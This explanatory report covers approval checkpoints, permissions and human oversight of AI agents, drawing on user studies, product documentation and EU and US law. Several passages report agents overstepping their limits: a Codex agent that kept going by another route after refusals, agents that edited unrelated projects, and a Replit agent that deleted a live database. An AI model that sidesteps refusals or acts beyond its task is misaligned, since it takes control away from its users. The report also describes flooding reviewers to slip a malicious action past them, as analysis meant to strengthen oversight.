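*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 59 academic papers, 21 agent products and 26 security add-ons. As of April 2026, 15 of the products asked for approval while the agent worked, 16 let people limit which files, tools or networks the agent could reach, and 14 let people write rules for it. Most combined at least two of these. The survey found no product that automatically judged actions against the user's original request, but Anthropic says Claude Code's auto mode now does this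 by default.

A single approval can cover anything from one command to several hours of work. The examples in the table come from the survey and from OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*.

| What the person approves | Example | What then runs without another question |
|---|---|---|
| One command | Manus, a general-purpose agent, asks before terminal commands | Nothing else |
| A type of action | A Codex user approves that type for the session | Similar actions until the session ends |
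| A plan | Devin, a coding agent, presents a plan and later the finished code | The steps in between |
| A session | GitHub's Copilot command-line agent accepts session-wide permissions | Everything those permissions cover |

According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, a Claude Code user who chooses "don't ask again" for a file edit gives permission until the session ends, but the same choice for a shell command permanently allows that command in that project. OpenAI lets Codex users set a general policy, under which the agent asks before any command outside a trusted set, asks only when it needs to leave its sandbox (a restricted environment on the computer), or never asks.

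Rules also differ in whether software enforces them. Many users write instructions in ordinary language in a file that the agent reads at the start of a session. Anthropic warns that these instructions affect what Claude tries to do but don't change what Claude Code allows. Enforceable rules usually have to be written in a configuration format or a programming language. Wang and colleagues point out that ordinary users therefore tend to get the least reliable protection.

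Even an enforceable rule can have gaps. In Claude Code, a rule against reading a certain file blocks the agent's own file tools and the common commands that display files, but it doesn't stop a Python script from opening the file. An "ask" setting may also fail to prompt the user. When Michael and Roesner set the Claude chatbot's email permission to "Needs approval", the chatbot sometimes created a draft without asking. They reproduced this at least three times in June and July 2026 and reported it to Anthropic.

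### Eighteen actions under three designs

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Ting Yan tested standing rules on people who don't work in the software industry. The 113 participants, all US residents, supervised a simulated assistant through one day. The assistant sorted the user's inbox and calendar, got the user to the airport and finished their travel plans.

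The day had 18 actions. Eleven were needed to do what the user had asked, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond the task, including attempts to buy a $25 lounge pass, permanently delete an old work timesheet and read the user's private messages. Every prompt described the action in plain language, including any amount, recipient or data involved.

One group approved or refused each action. In a second group, an AI model let eight necessary actions through and referred the other ten, including all seven overreaching ones, to the participant. The model never blocked an action by itself.

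The third group began by setting a rule for each of four categories of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Participants could let the assistant act automatically, require it to ask first, or forbid the action. Five necessary actions, such as adding the trip to the calendar, fell outside the categories and ran without a prompt.

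| | Approval of each action | Automated review with referral | Participants' own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts during the day | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average total time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, the group with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), letting through about 1.4 more overreaching actions per person. The rules group also blocked 14.5 points less than the automated review group, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after correcting for multiple comparisons. All three groups let most of the necessary actions through.

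Standing rules cut the number of prompts by about 40%, but they didn't reliably save time. The adjusted saving over per-action approval was 13 seconds, and the data are compatible with anything from a saving of 46 seconds to a loss of 21. The saving would probably grow over weeks of use, because people set the rules only once.

### Most of the rules said "ask"

The 35 people in the rules group set 140 rules, of which 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and only 10 were "allow". Sixteen participants chose "ask" for all four categories, so they still approved actions one at a time, except for the five actions that fell outside the categories.

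The group faced 245 overreaching actions, seven per person. "Allow" rules let 15 of them run, and "never" rules blocked 31. "Ask" rules sent the remaining 199 to the participants, who approved 133. Those approvals accounted for about 90% of the 148 overreaching actions that ran.

The rules group also approved a larger share of the overreaching actions they were asked about (66.8%, compared with 40.3% in the per-action group). Their approval rate was higher for all seven actions. For example, 65% of those asked let the assistant read their recent bank transactions, compared with 35% in the per-action group.

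Selection explains only a little of this. People who had banned a category never saw prompts for it, so those who did see them may have been more willing to approve. But if every "never" counts as a refusal and every "allow" as an approval, the rules group still accepted 60.4% of all overreaching actions. If they had refused prompts as often as the per-action group did, they would have accepted about 39%, roughly the same as that group.

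It is unclear why the people who set rules approved more of the overreaching actions. They may have felt that setting rules had already dealt with the risk. Or they may have seen a prompt triggered by their own "ask" rule as a sign that the assistant was behaving well, and so been readier to agree. The number of prompts is an unlikely explanation, because the automated review group saw about as many and approved only 46.1% of the overreaching actions. The three designs differed in when people decided, how broad each decision was and how many prompts they saw, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of writing one's own rules.

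Yan's recruitment could have distorted the result. The study first assigned people at random, then added more to the standing-rules group alone because it was too small. Among participants recruited before that, the gap between standing rules and per-action approval was even larger, at 25 points, but only 16 of them had standing rules.

The study was also a single simulation by one author. It took participants about 11 minutes, and they risked none of their own money or data. Actions outside the task may be welcome, too. All 31 people in the rules group who were asked about phoning the airport to confirm the flight said yes, and in real life they might have been glad of the call.

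### Would firmer rules have helped?

A standing "never" rule would have worked better for private information. Both private-data actions in the simulation were overreach, so the rule would have blocked no legitimate actions. Yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" and two chose "allow". If all 35 had chosen "never" for that category and changed nothing else, the group would have blocked about 54% of overreach instead of 40%.

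Participants couldn't have known this in advance, and "never" worked less well in the other three categories. The six "never" rules there blocked 11 overreaching actions but also 11 necessary ones. Someone who bans all spending to avoid paying for a lounge pass also blocks the ride to the airport. A rule such as "never buy anything I haven't asked for" would block the pass and allow the ride, but software would have to work out what the person had asked for.

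Of the 107 software practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues on permissions, 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% said the same of administrator-level control over a computer. These limits would be easy to write as "never" rules, but people who state a limit in a survey may not set it in a product. Before Yan's simulation began, participants said which kinds of action an assistant should never take. "Ask" rules later prompted them about 56 actions of those kinds, and they approved 24.

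### Why 60% here and 14% in the coding test?

People asked to approve each action in Yan's simulation blocked about 60% of overreach, while the paid testers in Anthropic's coding study stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands. Fatigue can't explain much of the difference, because the testers stopped only about 17% even early in their sessions.

Like Hossain's volunteers, Yan's participants had nothing else to do and faced frequent unwanted actions, which gave them an advantage over the coding testers. Yan's prompts described a purchase or a deletion in everyday words, while the testers had to interpret shell commands.

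Before the simulated day, Yan's participants also answered eight questions about what an assistant should do on its own. One described an assistant that buys an optional add-on or pass nobody asked for, and another described one that reads private messages. Both situations came up later in the day, so the questions gave participants something close to a briefing, while the coding testers had no such hint.

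Neither study varied these conditions one at a time, so the effect of each can only be guessed. The share of prompts that involve overreach may matter less than it seems. In the automated review group, seven of the ten prompts involved overreach, but people blocked no more than the group that saw all 18 actions. Clear wording and a briefing would be more useful to test, because a product could copy them.

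The studies also measured different things. Someone may refuse a $12 insurance policy just because they don't want insurance, and refusing it requires no technical knowledge. The 60% therefore includes some ordinary preferences about money and privacy, and people might be worse at noticing a command that would destroy their files.

### Permissions that outlast the task

People usually grant a session-wide permission with a particular task in mind, but the permission stays the same when the task changes. Suppose the investment firm's employee gives its agent access to the client folder at one o'clock to correct some addresses, then at three o'clock asks it to free up disk space. Because the software recorded only the folder and not the purpose, the agent can still change and delete files there, so it might remove old client records without asking.

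An agent can also go too far when the task hasn't changed. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that an agent given access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project had changed other projects too. Another found that an agent with full permission sometimes created extra files and edited the project's documentation. Neither agent exceeded its permissions, so no prompt or block would have appeared.

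Refusals can fail in a similar way. A third developer refused several of Codex's requests, and the agent then stopped asking and continued by another route. The developer couldn't tell whether the new route respected the limits that the refusals were meant to set. The software had treated each refusal as a ban on one action, but the developer may have meant to rule out the whole approach.

Permissions also tend to grow during a session, because each "always allow" adds to what the agent may do. Wang and colleagues found that only two products, Cursor (through its administrator settings) and OpenClaw, supported any narrowing of permissions. None showed users how far the agent's permissions had expanded over a session. They link overly broad access to a July 2025 accident in which an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a live database during a development task.

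Withdrawing a permission can be difficult too. In Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, Michael and Roesner found no way within the app to revoke access to a folder. New sessions started without the permission, but an old session still had it when reopened. Michael and Roesner also reviewed 21 permission systems proposed by researchers, and only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later.

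A narrow permission can still become dangerous if what it refers to changes. Anthropic's Claude Code offers a lasting approval only when the prompt can show everything the approval would allow, so that users don't unknowingly approve a whole group of commands. But if a developer permanently allows the command that runs a project's tests, and the agent later edits the test files, the approved command will run different code.

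Session-wide permission is easier to defend inside a sandbox, because the agent can do less damage there. Most developers seem to agree. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% said they were more willing to grant a permission in a controlled or isolated environment. Letting Claude Code act freely inside a sandbox also cut the number of prompts by 84%, according to an Anthropic figure that Wang and colleagues report. But the protection depends on someone having kept valuable files and live systems out of the sandbox.

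### What a repeated "allow" shows

Some proposed systems learn from a user's answers and stop asking about types of action that the user has approved many times. Two of those that Michael and Roesner reviewed update their rules from the user's choices, and the user cannot prevent or reverse the updates.

But people approve requests for many reasons. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that the requests had started to look alike, and "after that, I stopped caring". Another often approved requests without much thought because of a deadline. An approval given for either reason is weak evidence that the person would want the same action next week in a different project. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approvals alone shouldn't count as a request to automate the decision.

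High accuracy in predicting approvals doesn't solve this problem. Wang and colleagues report that AutoPermissions, a research system, predicts users' permission decisions with 85.1% accuracy. A program that always predicted "approve" would be right for 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, without any information about what users wanted. AutoPermissions deals with access to personal data, where people may refuse more often, so its accuracy could reflect real skill. The useful test would be how well it predicts refusals, especially those people made after reading the request.

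Software could instead use past approvals to suggest a rule and let the user decide. For example, Yan proposes that after a user approves several messages to the same person, an assistant could offer to send future messages to that person without asking. Someone who approves prompts by habit might accept the suggestion by habit too, but the damage would be limited if the rule covered only one recipient.

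### Payments under a mandate

People already approve some payments in advance, letting agents book flights and renew subscriptions without confirming each transaction. A mandate is an instruction that lets an agent pay within stated limits. Tang, a payments lawyer, advises companies to specify the type of transaction, the amount, the permitted merchants or categories, and the timing. The mandate should also define how much discretion the agent has over anything the user didn't mention.

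The investment firm might let its agent spend up to $5,000 on software from three named sellers before the end of June. This mandate covers a $4,000 purchase from one of them in May, but not a purchase from a fourth seller. Whether it covers two $3,000 purchases is unclear unless the mandate specifies whether the limit applies to each payment or to the total.

These terms are more precise than the four categories in Yan's experiment. Software can check an amount, a seller's name and a date against the mandate without inferring what the user meant, so the firm can make each one a hard limit.

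If the agent pays more than the mandate allows, the firm might expect its bank to treat the payment as unauthorised. But under US law, as Tang describes it, the answer depends mainly on how the agent paid:

| Payment | Is it authorised if the agent exceeded its instructions? |
|---|---|
| Electronic transfer from a consumer's account (Regulation E) | Presumably yes, if the consumer gave the agent the account credentials |
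| Consumer credit card (Regulation Z) | Arguably yes, if the agent had actual, implied or apparent authority |
| Commercial payment order, or any wire transfer (Uniform Commercial Code, Article 4A) | Generally binding, if the bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith |

Consumers can also dispute a credit card purchase if they didn't accept the goods or the seller didn't deliver them as agreed, and the merchant usually bears the loss. A consumer who just dislikes what the agent chose may be tempted to dispute the purchase on one of those grounds.

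The law is much less settled between the user and the company that provides the payment agent. No statute deals with an agent that exceeds its mandate, so courts would apply general common-law principles to what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what the records show.

Some disputes will arise even when the agent obeys every stated limit. In Tang's example, an agent books a connecting flight that meets all of the user's specifications but leaves only one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The user could argue that the mandate covered only tickets a person can use. The provider could avoid some of these disputes by making users review the terms before every purchase, but that would make the product less attractive.

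Card networks have started to set rules for how providers record a mandate. Visa requires a provider of agent payments to register with the network, verify and authenticate the user's instruction, apply controls that match the scope of the mandate, and keep records of the instruction and the details of each transaction. Mastercard has issued its own rules or guidance.

Tang argues that a provider should keep a fuller record than a ticked box or a voice command, one that shows what the user reviewed and authorised, when, and under what conditions. Following a network's rules will probably protect the provider from the network's penalties, but a customer can still sue for breach of contract or for a payment outside the mandate.

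Tang also advises providers to let users narrow or withdraw a mandate easily, and to apply the change before the next payment. Withdrawing it in the agent's app alone may not protect the user. Someone who has handed over payment credentials generally remains responsible to the bank for later payments until the bank is notified that the permission has ended, unless the bank breached its own security procedures.

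## How should approval checkpoints for AI agents be designed?

People approve most of the requests an agent sends them, and most of the standing rules they write only lead to more requests. A better checkpoint would ask for a person's attention only on the few actions where it could change the outcome. The firm would then need to check whether the person's attention did change outcomes. The evidence for the steps below ranges from controlled experiments to companies' accounts of their own products, and none of the studies tests all the steps together.

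### Sort actions by harm and reversibility

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends that companies require human approval for high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, and for irreversible ones, such as making a payment or permanently deleting a file. It also recommends approval for unusual behaviour, such as opening a database unrelated to the agent's job. Users may add their own checkpoints, for example for purchases above a certain amount.

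The framework's case studies include Dayos, a software company whose agent handles internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request by how bad an error would be, whether staff could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review it. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, now run without an engineer, and a reviewer later audits some of them. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. The agent doesn't handle the last 10%, which include security changes. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees but gives no error rates, so the case shows only that such a scheme is practical.

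A firm can also make some actions reversible by delaying them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a middle tier in which the agent notifies the user and gives them a short time, such as 30 seconds, to cancel. Thirty seconds helps only if somebody is watching, but many actions can wait much longer. If the investment firm sends its rejection letters the next morning, an employee has until then to withdraw one.

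Sorting is error-prone, partly because people disagree about what is risky. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had an AI model play a cautious, a pragmatic and a compliance-minded reviewer, and label 125 actions by coding agents. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of them safe, and the cautious one called 45 safe. Agreement among the three was 0.52, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Turan deliberately chose hard cases, and simulated reviewers with different instructions were bound to disagree somewhat. But a firm's managers may disagree too, and they should agree on what counts as risky before the agent starts instead of leaving the decision to whoever is on duty.

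Sorting actions by what they could affect also helps, because a harmful action may look routine. The agents in *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for scientific computing, can edit files in the user's project folders without asking. They must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory, because an edit there could change an agent's own permission settings.

### Set limits that no click can lift

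Software should decide some actions without sending them to a reviewer. Huang and Zhou (2026) propose in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* that software first block anything on a list of banned actions, then allow anything on a list of low-risk ones, and send the rest to a person. With this order, a broad permission can't override a ban, and an action that nobody foresaw goes to a person instead of running automatically.

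IMDA advises companies to build limits into the system where they can, instead of relying on instructions to the agent. If an agent must not delete customer records, the database should reject its deletion requests. Another case study describes Terminal 3, a data privacy company whose agent runs the monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director caps the total bank transfer, and secure hardware blocks any action outside the limits.

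The best evidence for hard limits is the Citigroup case, where the FCA found that they stopped orders after the trader had overridden the warnings. Some limits are less firm than their name suggests. Anthropic uses "hard denies" for actions that auto mode should never approve, such as sending secrets outside the company. Unlike a spending cap, which needs only arithmetic, these rely on an AI model to recognise the action, and the model could miss it.

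Actions that are safe one at a time can still do damage together, so Huang and Zhou recommend layers of limits, such as on files, network access, the rate of requests and the total budget. Tighter limits also block useful work, and the firm will sometimes need to change them. As in trading, the employee on duty shouldn't be able to change the limits alone.

### Ask about the plan, and again when it changes

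Within those limits, one approval can cover a whole task if it settles the details that matter. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes an agent that runs laboratory experiments. A person gives one approval covering the objective, the method, the candidate samples, the injection volume and the budget. The agent then can't choose other samples or exceed the budget. The person can stop the agent at any time, but can't stop an injection the instrument has already begun.

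Approving a vague plan gives much less protection than approving a detailed one. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch a low-level error in a later step, such as a wrong account number. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends showing the user the plan first, then asking for confirmation again whenever a step is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the ordinary scope.

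Simple software can detect departures only from terms stated in the plan. If the investment firm's plan is to renew ten licences with the current supplier for one year at no more than $400 each, a new supplier or a three-year contract triggers a new approval request. If the plan is just to "renew the licences", neither does. IMDA suggests letting people edit a plan before the agent starts, which lets the employee add the missing terms.

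Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, does something similar for single commands, according to IMDA. If a developer has permanently allowed a command that downloads documentation, and a later version of it also writes an unexpected file to the computer, CodeBuddy can ask for fresh approval. These working examples don't show how many harmful actions a second request would stop.

### Show what the action will change

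The experiment by Hossain and colleagues supports showing reviewers an action's overall effect instead of only a short description.

CodeBuddy explains complicated commands in plain language. For a database backup, it gives the copy's location and confirms that the original won't change. But an agent's explanation of its own command can be wrong, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that explanations can increase misplaced trust. Where possible, the approval screen should also show facts that ordinary software reads from the action itself, such as the recipient, the amount and the number of files the agent will delete.

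Reviewers also need to know what to check. In a preliminary study for *Looks Fine to Me*, 12 users accepted plausible results without evaluating them thoroughly and realised this only afterwards. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends listing the claims that a reviewer must establish before accepting the agent's work. If the investment firm's agent proposes refusing an applicant, those claims might be that the fraud report concerns the same person and that the income figure is current.

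### Limit the number of requests

Even clear requests are hard to judge if there are too many of them. Turan models a reviewer who catches everything up to a certain number of requests, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. If the reviewer's capacity is 25 requests, reliability falls to 50% at the 50th request and 20% at the 65th.

In the model, software scores the 125 actions for risk and refers those above a threshold to the reviewer. Dangerous actions run without review if it refers too few, but if it refers too many, the reviewer tires and approves the dangerous ones.

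| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to refer | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the software refers everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action behind harmless ones. With a capacity of 25 and software that refers 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions are enough for the attack to succeed 40% of the time. If the software refers only 26% of routine actions, the attack fails until the attacker adds about 100 harmless ones.

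These results depend on the assumption that attention declines in this way, which Turan hasn't measured in people. Airport baggage screening provides some evidence for it. The Swiss research centre CASRA (2018) describes a study in which screeners under a high workload began to miss more after ten minutes. Their detection rate fell by 2% at first, then faster as the shift went on.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that no single review time suits every task. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer, by risk level and time period. IMDA advises refusing an action by default when no supervisor is reachable. Actions should also be refused when the reviewer's queue is full, because otherwise an attacker could get an action approved by flooding the reviewer.

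### Keep reviewers alert and skilled

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on what Lisanne Bainbridge called the irony of automation in 1983: the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when the machine fails. An account officer who spends two years approving an agent's drafts may lose the ability to notice a bad one.

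They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate agents on users' reactions, so if tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident, training could favour agents that write confident summaries, which are even easier to approve without checking.

Their remedies include changes to both the software and the job. Reviewers can record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, so that it doesn't anchor their judgement. Employers can require breaks, rotate people between tasks, and have them regularly do the underlying work without AI. Reviewers shouldn't benefit from approving, and employers should remove targets that reward speed, such as the scorecards Cigna used for its doctors.

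One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent's user has to follow and authorise a plan as it unfolds. Another objection is that better tools will solve the problem. They agree tools are necessary, but doubt that any interface can make up for an exhausting shift or a reviewer's lack of skill.

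Both replies are plausible, but the position paper draws mainly on research into earlier kinds of automation and doesn't test whether the remedies help people catch more of an agent's errors. It also cites early evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce overreliance. A firm that adopts these measures will have to test whether they work for its own reviewers.

### Plant known errors

Airports have tested their baggage screeners this way for decades. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration was introducing threat image projection, which adds images of guns and other dangerous items to X-rays of passengers' bags and records whether the screener notices. Airports typically do this with 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who presses the alarm button learns at once whether the item was fake. If it was, the screener checks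 the bag again without the added image.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed nearly 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners who caught more of the fake items also did better in covert tests, in which people tried to bring real prohibited items through the checkpoint. On average, screeners caught the prohibited items in 79% of the covert tests, a lower rate than for the fake images. Scores on planted items are therefore better for comparing reviewers or time periods than for predicting how many real errors reviewers will catch.

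A reliable score takes many tests. About 100 per screener were enough for a first indication of who was doing well, as long as the images weren't too easy. If a low score has consequences for the screener, such as compulsory retraining, Buser and colleagues recommend a higher standard of reliability, which took an average of 214 tests.

The same method works for AI agents. The safety company Apollo Research planted attacks in records of real coding sessions to test Anthropic's auto mode. After Anthropic strengthened auto mode, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) finds no comparable public test of the human reviewers who handle the cases such monitors escalate. According to the same paper, less than 0.01% of agent activity reaches dedicated human safety review.

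The investment firm could add an invented applicant to the queue, with a recommendation to refuse based on another person's fraud conviction. The system must intercept the reviewer's answer so that no letter goes out. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also suggests using past cases. Reviewers with plenty of time first establish the right answer to a case, and the firm then measures how often people reach it under a normal workload.

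Planted errors use up time that could go to real cases. Reviewers may also learn to recognise them. In an earlier study, screeners thought about a third of the fake images looked unrealistic. Mitchell and colleagues add that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may try to score well on the measure instead of serving its purpose. But planted errors also make problems less rare, which should help reviewers stay alert to real ones.

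### Check a random sample afterwards

The firm can test the reviewer by planting errors, but most actions will run without review. It can estimate how often those actions go wrong by having someone closely examine a random sample.

Suppose 1% of actions are wrong. The probability that *n* randomly chosen actions are all correct is 0.99 to the power of *n*, which falls just below 5% when *n* is 299. A random sample of 299 actions therefore has a 95% chance of including at least one error. If the checker finds none, the firm can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1%.

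Plant health inspectors use the same calculation to decide how much of a shipment to examine. IPPC's *A Practical Manual of Methodologies for Sampling of Consignments* gives 95% as the usual confidence level and assumes that inspectors recognise every problem they see. If the firm's checker recognised only 80% of errors, the sample would have to be larger.

| Share of actions that are wrong | Sample needed if the checker recognises every error | Sample needed if the checker recognises 80% |
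|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 74 |
| 1% | 299 | 373 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,744 |

Samples usually miss rare events. If one action in 10,000 is a disaster, a sample of 299 has only a 3% chance of including one. The plant health organisation NAPPO notes that sampling can never prove that a pest is absent, only that it is rarer than some level. Sampling also finds errors after the damage is done. Hard limits are therefore needed to prevent disasters, while sampling suits frequent, modest mistakes, such as paying slightly too much for software.

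### The investment firm's afternoon, redesigned

The firm could apply these steps to its agent's 60 actions as follows. The numbers are illustrative.

| | Run within limits | Go to the employee | Hard limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 software purchases | 8 from approved sellers, for up to $500 and one year | 2, one from a new seller and one with a three-year contract | $5,000 in total for the afternoon |
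| 20 account applications | 12 clear acceptances | 8 doubtful cases and proposed refusals | The agent cannot send a refusal |
| 30 share orders | 27 that follow the plan, for up to €10,000 each | 3 that are larger or depart from the plan | €50,000 for each order and €300,000 in total |
| Total | 47 | 13 | |

New customers can't trade until the next morning, so the firm has time to correct a wrong acceptance. A share order lapses if the employee doesn't answer within 15 minutes.

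The employee is on duty for 240 minutes. Approving the plan at one o'clock takes 10 minutes. The eight applications take 10 minutes each, the two purchases 5 minutes each, and the three orders 4 minutes each. One planted application takes 10 more, for a total of 122 minutes. The other 118 minutes are for breaks, phone calls to applicants and any further requests if the agent departs from its plan.

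For each of the 13 referred actions, the firm records what the screen showed, which documents the employee opened, how long the review took and the reason for the decision. For applications, it also records what the employee thought before seeing the agent's recommendation. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* suggests tracking how often people approve without opening the available evidence, which is a clearer warning sign than a high approval rate. For the other 47 actions, the log shows which rule allowed each one.

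The next morning, a colleague checks 10 of those 47 at random. If exactly one of the 47 was wrong, the colleague has a 21% chance of picking it. At that rate, reaching 299 checks takes 30 working days. Even then, the firm should also count each type of action separately, because an overall error rate of 1% could mean that about 4% of the acceptances were wrong and everything else was right.

The planted applications build up slowly too. At one each afternoon, the firm needs 20 weeks to plant 100. If the employee catches 80 of those, the true catch rate for such cases is probably within about eight percentage points of 80%. With the same catch rate on only 20 applications, the margin would be roughly 18 points.

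### Fewer clicks, stricter rules

This arrangement is probably safer than 60 quick approvals, but the firm's log now shows that nobody approved 47 of the actions. The lack of approval makes little legal difference to the purchases or the share orders.

The 12 acceptances, by contrast, are now solely automated, whereas the firm could describe them as human decisions when the employee clicked to approve each one. Opening an account creates a contract, which is arguably a legal effect, so data protection law may apply to these decisions even though the applicants got what they wanted. If it does, the firm takes on the duties that come with automation.

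As regulators interpret the law, a competitor that kept the approval button but spent only three seconds on each application would also have made automated decisions. But a regulator would have to prove this from the competitor's records, while the redesigned firm's log shows that no person took part. The firm with the better checkpoints may therefore take on duties that the careless one avoids. If the law counted any click as human involvement, as courts once did for telephone diallers, the competitor would not have those duties at all.

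The firm's lawyers might suggest sending the 12 acceptances back to the employee. At 10 minutes each, reviewing them would add 120 minutes, for a total of 242 in a 240-minute afternoon. The employee would have to hurry, and the applicants facing refusal would lose some of the time the redesign had given them.

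## What could the law test instead of whether a person approved?

If the law accepts any click as human involvement, it will treat the redesigned investment firm's decisions as automated but not those of its careless competitor. Legislators could avoid this by making duties depend on what the agent can do without a person, on how much is at stake, or on evidence that review catches errors. They could also impose the same duties whether or not anyone approved. Parts of existing law already take each of these approaches.

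### What the agent can do alone

Under a capability test, the law would cover any agent able to complete an action without a person, even if someone clicked to approve it. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act, an American law, shows how far such a test can reach. It covers equipment with the "capacity" to dial numbers automatically. In 2015, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) interpreted "capacity" to include what a device could do with extra software. ACA International, a trade association for debt collectors, and several companies challenged the interpretation in court.

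In *ACA International v. FCC*, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit rejected the FCC's interpretation in March 2018. Anyone can add dialling software to a smartphone by downloading an app, so the FCC's interpretation made every smartphone an automatic dialler. The judges gave the example of someone who gets a new acquaintance's number from a mutual friend and texts an invitation to a social gathering. Without the acquaintance's prior consent, the sender would have broken federal law and owed at least $500.

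Within weeks, a federal court in Nevada cited the decision when it held that a "Manual Clicker Application" was not an automatic dialler, according to The Regulatory Review's *Federal Appeals Court Calls Off Agency's Robocall Ruling* (2018). Striking down an overly broad capability test therefore helped companies that employed people to click. When the Supreme Court narrowed the definition in 2021, it too was concerned that a broad one could cover "virtually all modern cell phones", according to the Congressional Research Service's *What Is an Autodialer (Part II)?*.

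AI agents would raise the same problem, since almost any chatbot could trade shares if someone gave it the right tool and a brokerage account. A narrower test would count only the tools, accounts and permissions the agent already has, and would assume that a person approves every request. It would cover an agent that sends an order after a click, however the firm had set up the approval screen, but not a chatbot without a brokerage account. The definition in UNCITRAL's Model Law comes close to this with the phrase "necessary review", though little in the Model Law depends on that definition.

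The narrower test would also reward hard limits. The redesigned firm's agent can't send a refusal, while the competitor's agent sends one as soon as the employee clicks, so only the competitor's refusals would be covered. But the competitor could also avoid coverage by paying someone to copy the agent's recommendations into letters all afternoon. The agent would still decide every case in practice, even though it couldn't send a refusal itself. The EU Court of Justice dealt with this problem in SCHUFA by considering how strongly lenders relied on the score, which a test of capability alone would ignore.

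### What is at stake

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, requires a human to make certain types of decision. It protects people who work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo, and its rules on algorithms cover the self-employed as well as employees. Under article 10(5), a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any other equally harmful decision. Software can still assign deliveries and set pay.

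These decisions can end someone's income overnight, and some of them are wrong. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. The figures are only a rough guide, because Human Rights Watch campaigns for stronger rules and the workers described their own cases.

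Article 10(5) doesn't define what a person must do to "take" a decision, so a platform could hire someone to click "suspend" for every account that its software flags. The Amsterdam court found Uber's human reviews similarly symbolic. A stakes test identifies the decisions for which human judgement is worth the cost, but it can't ensure that anyone exercises it.

The directive partly makes up for this with duties that apply even when a person has approved the decision, because they cover decisions that automated systems "take or support". A platform must give written reasons no later than the day a suspension takes effect, and must answer a request for review within two weeks. The staff who oversee the software need the authority to override it, and the platform can't dismiss or discipline them for doing their job. Fines can reach the GDPR's upper limit of €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover,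 whichever is higher.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to a count by the news site EUobserver cited in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive. Eurofound (2026) reports that Germany had not published a draft by late September, although the upper house of its parliament had asked the government for a bill.

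People generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so most platform workers in the other 23 countries can't yet rely on Article 10(5). They do have Article 22 of the GDPR. In August, Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems, according to Simet and Bacciarelli.

### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's oversight duties also depend on stakes, because they apply to a list of high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring. The current wording, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires companies that supply these systems to design them so that the people assigned to oversee them can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Adding an approval button alone doesn't meet that duty. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) describes it as a requirement that a human be able to override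 the system, not just be present.

Article 14 requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee ligament injuries from scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. But awareness may not help much. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, warning recruiters and bankers that the AI could lead them to discriminate had no measurable effect on how much they followed it.

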